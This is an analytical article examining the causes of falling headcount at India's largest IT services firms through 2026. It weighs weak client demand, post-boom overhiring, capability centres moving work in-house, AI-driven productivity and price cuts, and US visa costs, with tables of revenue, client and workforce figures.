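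Advertised jobs also take time to fill, because experienced recruits usually have to serve out a notice period first. December's openings will therefore affect headcount mainly in 2027. The series was a poor guide to the quarter after the June low, when four of the five largest firms added staff, many of them graduates. For the same reasons, Xpheno could correctly report that demand for recruits was growing in the same months that its count of people employed fell.

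According to Ghosh, India's IT workforce is projected to grow by 4–5% in FY27, based on current openings. The five largest firms increased their headcount by about 1% in the first half. To match the projection, they would have to add another 45,000 to 60,000 people by March 2027, well above Vasu's forecast of fewer than 30,000–40,000 for the whole year. The projection covers the whole sector, so faster growth at smaller firms could make up part of the difference, but it looks optimistic for the largest ones.

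### Clients that hire less

Clients of the kind these firms serve are also hiring less. *Working with AI* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies and published the results on 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the study consists of 66 anonymous interviews at US companies ranging from start-ups to law firms, manufacturers and hauliers.

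Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Ten companies had hired more, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. Only leaving posts empty makes a workforce smaller, so "hiring less" at most of these companies probably means slower growth in headcount. One firm cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent took over some of the checking. A start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026).

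Anthropic interviewed its own customers. Companies that pay for Claude are more likely than others to have found a use for it, and their managers have some reason to describe the purchase as a success. The researchers chose the sample for variety and stress that it doesn't represent the economy. The interviewees also had to guess how many people they would have hired without AI, and it is hard to separate AI's effect on hiring from the effect of how business was going. The two-thirds figure is close to the 65% in ICRIER's survey of firms in India, but that survey has similar weaknesses.

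The finding most relevant to Indian IT firms, reported by Huxiu, is that nine of the companies had cut the software development, customer service or legal work they send to outside suppliers. Contractors abroad were particularly affected, and Anthropic's researchers called this a possible early warning for jobs in international business services, according to Faisal.

An American company that ends such a contract doesn't have to dismiss any of its own employees. Its Indian supplier may not have to either, if it can move the team to other clients and hire fewer people that year. A decision in the US can then reduce the number of jobs in India without either company reporting a layoff.

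## Weak client spending and work moved in-house

The largest Indian IT firms would probably have cut hiring after 2022 even without AI. Clients began postponing projects just after the firms had hired record numbers of people, and some clients moved work from suppliers to their own offices in India. Weak spending explains the loss of about 70,000 employees at the five largest firms in FY24 well. It explains less of what followed, because other employers of Indian technology staff kept growing.

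Each cause should leave a different pattern in the figures:

| Cause | Revenue | Headcount | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak client spending | Slows or falls | Follows revenue | Falls at all levels |
| Correction of overhiring | Little effect | Falls for a year or two, then steadies | Pauses, then resumes |
| Clients move work in-house | Slows or falls at IT firms | Follows revenue at IT firms, but rises at clients' Indian offices | Shifts from IT firms to their clients |
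| Subcontractors replace employees | Little effect | Falls | Fewer new employees, higher subcontracting costs |
| AI raises output per person | Depends on prices | Grows more slowly than the amount of work | Falls most in routine jobs |

Weak client spending and work that clients move in-house look much the same in an IT firm's accounts, so telling them apart requires figures for the whole industry.

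### Revenue growth since FY22

India's ten largest listed IT companies (the six firms and four smaller ones) increased their combined sales by 43% between FY21 and FY26, to $93.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). Most of that growth came early. The ten companies' sales grew by only 3.6% in FY26. IT services revenue has grown by less than 5% a year since FY24, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026), an interview with Aditya Jhaver, a director at the credit-rating agency Crisil. If that also applies to the ten companies, their sales must have grown by at least about 12% a year in FY22 and FY23.

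The number of large clients stopped rising at about the same time. CareEdge's *Muted Demand and Prolonged Deal Closures to Hold Back IT Revenue* gives the yearly change in how many clients spent at least a certain amount with the five largest firms:

| Client spends at least | FY21 | FY22 | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | +100 | +419 | +330 | +36 | +42 |
| $10m | +22 | +144 | +97 | +40 | −10 |
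| $100m | −1 | +25 | +7 | +5 | −1 |

The sudden drop in FY24 is good evidence that clients had stopped expanding their orders. A price cut can also push a client below one of these thresholds, but AI had barely affected prices by then.

FY25 was the five largest firms' weakest year in recent memory, according to an article on Magzter. Revenue fell at two of them, and none grew by more than 4.5%. According to the article, the causes were a shortage of very large deals, low demand and geopolitical tensions that made clients cautious.

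Infosys reported revenue growth of 3.1% for FY26 in *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026), and HCLTech (2026) reported 3.9%, while TCS's revenue fell by 2.4%. These rates are in constant currency, which excludes exchange-rate movements. Prokerala's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026) reported that Infosys's revenue for July–September 2026 was 11% higher than a year earlier in rupees, but only 1.5% higher in constant currency.

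By a rough estimate, weak revenue could account for a little over 60% of the fall in TCS's workforce in FY26. Revenue fell 2.4% that year. If the workforce had shrunk at the same rate, TCS would have lost about 14,600 people, but it lost 23,460. Some of the weakness in revenue may itself come from AI-related price cuts.

### Guidance and forecasts for FY27

The year began with some optimism. In February 2026, TCS, Infosys and HCLTech signalled better demand for FY27 and a return of discretionary spending, meaning projects that clients can postpone, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. Since then, the two firms that publish a range for the full year have moved in opposite directions:

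| Firm | FY26 growth | FY27 guidance, April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys | 3.1% | 1.5–3.5% | 1.5–3% | 1–2% |
| HCLTech | 3.9% | 1–4% | 1–4% | 2.5–4% |

The October ranges come from two articles by Dhruvaraj (2026), *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* and *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21% YoY, narrows FY27 revenue guidance*. Weak sales to retailers and technology companies contributed to Infosys's guidance cut, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Growth Outlook as Retail and Tech Sales Weaken* (2026). Wipro gives a range only for the coming quarter. HFS Research reported in *AI grows, but IT top line still lags* (2026) that in July Wipro expected between a 1.5% decline and 0.5% growth.

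Hiring doesn't follow guidance closely from quarter to quarter. Infosys added 4,480 employees in a quarter that ended with a lower forecast, probably because it had arranged much of its graduate hiring long before.

The rating agencies expect revenue growth to remain slow. In February, ICRA forecast that the dollar revenue of a sample of 15 firms would grow 3–4% in FY27, after 3.6% in FY25 and an estimated 2–3% in FY26. By July, Crisil expected growth of only 1–3% in FY27 and 2–4% the year after, according to *Indian IT Growth Stays Muted at 1-3% Amid AI Disruption* (2026). Crisil's sample of 26 firms earns 55% of the industry's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IT Services Revenue Growth and Net Headcount Addition To Remain Muted*. Crisil's range presumably excludes most of the effect of the weaker rupee, because rupee revenue at TCS and Infosys has been growing by more than 10%.

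Both agencies expect little net hiring. Crisil says mid-sized IT companies have kept growing at double-digit rates, partly through acquisitions. It expects them to grow at high single-digit rates over the next two years. Weak client spending alone doesn't explain why mid-sized companies have done so much better than the largest firms.

### Why large contracts produce little growth

Infosys cut its guidance on the day it reported $5.2 billion of large deals for the quarter, including one worth more than $2 billion. Large deals can coincide with lower guidance because firms announce a contract's total value when they sign it but earn the money over several years. Part of that total also often replaces an older contract with the same client.

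Infosys signed $14.9 billion of large deals in FY26, of which 55%, or about $8.2 billion, was new business. If those deals last five years on average, they add about $1.6 billion a year, or 8% of the company's revenue. Infosys now expects to grow by 1–2%. The other 6–7 percentage points must have disappeared somewhere: in contracts that ended or shrank, in lower prices, and in projects that haven't started. (The five-year term is an assumption.)

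In August 2025 ICRA found that IT firms had been taking longer to turn contracts into revenue over the previous four to six quarters, despite record orders in January–March. It blamed clients who put off decisions or concentrated on cutting costs, and a growing backlog of projects that firms had won but not carried out. Firms have no reason to hire for these projects until they start. Deals that clients sign to save money also tend to need fewer people than the arrangements they replace.

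### Where AI holds back spending

AI is probably one reason clients delay. Anuj Sethi, a senior director at Crisil, said that AI was slowing the execution of deals as clients reassessed their technology spending. A bank that expects AI to make a software upgrade much cheaper next year has good reason to wait.

AI also competes for the same budgets. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) reports a survey of senior executives at companies that buy technology, in which 90% were giving AI a larger share of their digital budgets in 2026. Some of that money goes to Indian IT firms, and some to the makers of AI models, software and chips. An IT firm that loses a project this way will see it as weak demand, even though the client's total spending hasn't fallen. Banks may be next to shift their spending. The brokerage Kotak Institutional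 Equities expects their use of AI agents to put further pressure on Indian IT firms' traditional revenue, according to webindia123's *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure* (2026).

AI could have caused only a small part of the early slowdown. Growth had already dropped below 5% in FY24, and HCLTech's chief executive said in April 2026 that very little of AI's effect on prices had reached the company's results.

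AI probably explains much more of the weak growth in FY27. The bank Nomura estimates that AI price cuts will take 3–4% off the firms' revenue this year, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Adding that to Crisil's forecast suggests revenue would grow 4–7% without the cuts. The ten largest listed companies grew by about 5.5% a year between FY18 and FY21, so FY27 might have looked like a fairly ordinary pre-boom year. This estimate is rough because Nomura and Crisil may not cover the same firms. Nomura also thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, since much of the business has already been through one round of price cuts.

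Jhaver goes further and calls the slowdown in revenue and hiring more structural than cyclical. He expects that even double-digit revenue growth wouldn't return workforce growth to its former 6–8% a year, because five or six people with AI tools may do work that once took ten. That saving is much larger than the 10–15% TCS reports. His argument is more convincing as a forecast than as an explanation of FY24, when revenue and headcount stalled together.

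### After the hiring boom

Overhiring should produce one large fall in headcount and then have no further effect, and the five largest firms' figures mostly fit this pattern. In *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015*, Kumar reports a loss of about 69,000 people in FY24, a gain of 12,718 in FY25 and a loss of 6,981 in FY26. The five firms reportedly added 16,055 people in the first half of FY27, which left them with about 47,000 fewer employees in September 2026 than in March 2023.

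That is only about an eighth of the roughly 354,000 people they added in FY22 and FY23. They kept most of the rest because revenue also grew. If they still had far more people than they needed, revenue per employee would be lower than before the boom, but it rose from around $50,000 in FY20–FY24 to about $53,000 in FY26. Overhiring therefore explains much of the fall in FY24 but probably little of any decline in 2026.

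A surplus may remain in some grades, however, because the firms hired experienced people on high salaries during the boom, according to Das and Shinde. A firm with such a surplus can hire graduates while it reduces its mid-level staff.

US technology employers went through a similar cycle. By Kumar's figures, jobs in the US information sector fell about 12%, from over 3.12 million in late 2022 to 2.74 million in September 2026, compared with a fall of about 3% at the five Indian firms since March 2023. The comparison is loose because the US category includes telecoms, broadcasting and film, while many of the Indian firms' clients are banks, retailers and manufacturers.

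### How a client moves work in-house

Suppose a US bank pays an IT firm $60,000 a year for each of 100 engineers in Bengaluru, and decides to move 60 of those jobs to a global capability centre (GCC), its own office in India. The bank can set up the office itself or pay a specialist to build and run it for the first few years. It then recruits 60 engineers, perhaps including some from the IT firm. For a few months, the IT firm's engineers explain the software to the new team while both work on it. When the contract is renewed, the bank reduces it to 40 engineers.

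The IT firm loses $3.6 million a year in revenue and needs 60 fewer people, unless it can place them with another client. Its revenue per employee stays at $60,000. India still has 100 engineers working on the bank's software, and their work is still an export because the bank in New York pays its Indian subsidiary for it. AI would instead reduce the total number of engineers.

According to Business Standard's *Indian IT firms turn to GCC acquisitions as organic revenue growth falters* (2026), the centres became a direct threat to IT firms between 2015 and 2020, when a large part of the technology work that parent companies had outsourced moved in-house to the centres. IT firms now try to earn money by helping clients set up and run centres, but they have less than 15% of the market for building new ones.

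The centres employed about 2.36 million people in FY26, according to Nasscom's *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026), which summarises research done with the consultancy Zinnov. In the table, the centres' FY21 figures come from IBTimes India, and the last two rows come from Business Standard.

| | FY21 | FY26 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
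| Number of GCCs | about 1,600 | 2,117 | 5.8% |
| GCC staff | about 1.7m | 2.36m | 6.8% |
| GCC revenue | $61.4bn | $98.4bn | 9.9% |
| Sales of the ten largest listed IT companies | about $65bn | $93.3bn | 7.4% |
| India's software services exports | $100bn | $203.7bn | 15.3% |

In FY26, exports grew by 12.8% and the ten companies' sales by 3.6%. Their sales had fallen to 45.8% of exports, from a peak of 71.9% in FY18. The decline began more than four years before ChatGPT was released, which suggests a cause other than generative AI. G Chokkalingam, who runs the research firm Equinomics, told Business Standard that clients' in-house centres had taken market share from the IT companies.

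GCCs probably don't account for all of the shift. Their revenue grew faster than the ten companies' sales but much more slowly than exports, so either something else grew faster than exports or the coverage of the statistics changed. The percentages are also not true market shares. In FY21 the ten companies and the centres together earned about $126 billion, more than the $100 billion of recorded exports, because the companies' sales include work their foreign subsidiaries do abroad. The companies' share is also at its lowest in at least 21 years on Business Standard's narrower measure, which counts only the parent companies' foreign-currency revenue.

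The size of the gap depends on which export figure is right. Nasscom estimated in February that technology exports would reach $246 billion in FY26, a rise of 5.6%. In November, Business Standard attributed a figure of $264.4 billion to Nasscom, which would be a rise of 13.3%. The higher figure may be a revision, and its growth rate is close to the growth in the central bank's export data.

### Who added 135,000 jobs?

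Nasscom estimates that India's technology workforce grew by 135,000 people in FY26, from 5.82 million to 5.95 million, after growing by 133,000 the year before (Shrikanth G, 2026, *Nasscom outlook*). The five largest IT firms lost about 7,000 people in the same year, so the rest of the industry must have added about 142,000.

Nasscom's figures cover much more than IT services, which bring in only $149 billion of the industry's $315 billion revenue. The rest comes from business-process work, engineering and research, software products and hardware. Jhaver said there had been virtually no net hiring for two years, after about 96,000 additions in FY23. His FY23 figure is close to the 84,000–86,000 at the five largest firms, so he was probably describing a sample of large companies. Nasscom also counts start-ups, hardware makers and capability centres, which would explain why its figures appear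 to contradict his.

The estimate also has a different date from Xpheno's figure of 24,422. Nasscom published it on 24 February 2026, before the financial year had ended, so it includes nothing from April onwards. Nasscom may also revise it. In the same month, Nasscom raised its estimate of the industry's FY25 revenue by 5%, from $283 billion to $297 billion. That revision is more than twice the 2.3% workforce growth Nasscom reports.

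Capability centres probably added most of the new jobs in FY26. Their staff grew by about 130,000 a year on average between FY21 and FY26, and growth at that pace would account for nearly the whole increase in FY26. They may have added fewer people that year, because Nasscom and Zinnov describe their hiring as moderate and say companies now prefer retraining and AI to adding staff.

Not all of these jobs would otherwise have gone to IT firms. Nasscom and Zinnov found that 96% of centres established after FY21 were responsible for a product or group of products from the start. Much of that work may never have been available to an outside supplier.

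If the centres were hiring away large numbers of the IT firms' staff, attrition should be high, but it has stayed at around 13%, far below the 23% of early 2022. Xpheno's count of job openings at employers other than IT services firms fell over the year to December 2026, which is further evidence against this explanation. Work moving in-house seems to have steadily slowed the firms' growth over many years, and seems a poor explanation for a sudden fall in 2026.

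### Where senior staff went

Xpheno's count of more than 7,700 senior people who left seven large firms in the twelve months to August 2025 gives a more direct view of movement between the two kinds of employer. The table converts the shares that Das and Shinde reported into approximate numbers:

| Next employer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Capability centres, in senior roles | 48% | 3,700 |
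| Other large or mid-sized IT firms | 43% | 3,300 |
| Other companies | 9% | 700 |

Capability centres are an important destination for senior people. But 3,700 is small compared with the roughly 130,000 jobs the centres add in an average year, and the data don't cover the younger engineers who make up most of the workforce. Moves between the seven firms also don't change their combined headcount.

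Xpheno didn't separate resignations from dismissals, so its count of moves to GCCs includes both managers recruited with a better offer and managers who found a job there after losing their old one. Only the first group is evidence that the centres took staff the IT firms wanted to keep. Pareekh Jain, a consultant, told Das and Shinde that firms had become very selective about replacing people who left, so some firms may have been glad to see senior staff go. The twelve months also ended before most of TCS's dismissals and before the year to September 2026 began.

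### Centres that move to IT firms

In 2026, however, some companies sold their capability centres to Indian IT firms. TCS bought the Indian centre of the US electronics retailer Best Buy, reportedly for ₹20 billion. HCLTech bought the insurer Guardian Life's Indian centre, and Wipro bought Mindsprint, the IT unit of the agricultural company Olam, in a deal that should bring in about $1 billion over eight years.

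Some centres are sold because they never became important to their parent companies, lacked strong local management or grew without gaining specialist skills, Business Standard reported. It cited an estimate that 30% of centres set up since 2021, or about 150, have stopped developing.

When such a sale closes, the centre's employees join the IT firm's payroll, which raises the firm's headcount without adding technology jobs in India. Part of the firms' growth in 2026 could come from these deals, but it is unclear how many people they transferred. Nomura expects more sales over the next 12 to 24 months.

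The increase may not last. These contracts usually promise the seller savings. The brokerage Ambit Capital pointed out that annual revenue from two earlier TCS deals of this kind, with Pramerica and Postbank, fell by 70–80% over their term. If headcount falls with revenue, a purchase that adds staff this year leads to reductions later.

### Visas and subcontractors

In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for the H-1B, the visa on which Indian engineers often work at American clients' offices. An IT firm that can't afford to send an engineer can employ someone locally, which leaves its worldwide headcount unchanged. It can instead persuade the client to let the engineer work from India, or use a subcontractor, which keeps the revenue but adds nobody to the payroll.

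Business Standard reported in October 2026 that subcontracting costs had surged as visa policies tightened and demand for some skills exceeded supply. However, HCLTech and Infosys expected their subcontracting costs to remain stable. TCS took on more subcontractors, but it also increased its own headcount in each of the three quarters to September 2026, so the subcontractors seem to have added to its workforce rather than replaced employees.

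Replacing all 24,422 employees with US subcontractors at $100,000 each a year would cost $2.4 billion, or 3% of the five largest firms' annual revenue. An increase that large would be hard to reconcile with stable costs at two of the three largest firms.

Tighter visas also don't help explain a fall in a count of employees in India. An engineer who can't move to the US stays on the Indian payroll, as long as the firm has work for them in India.
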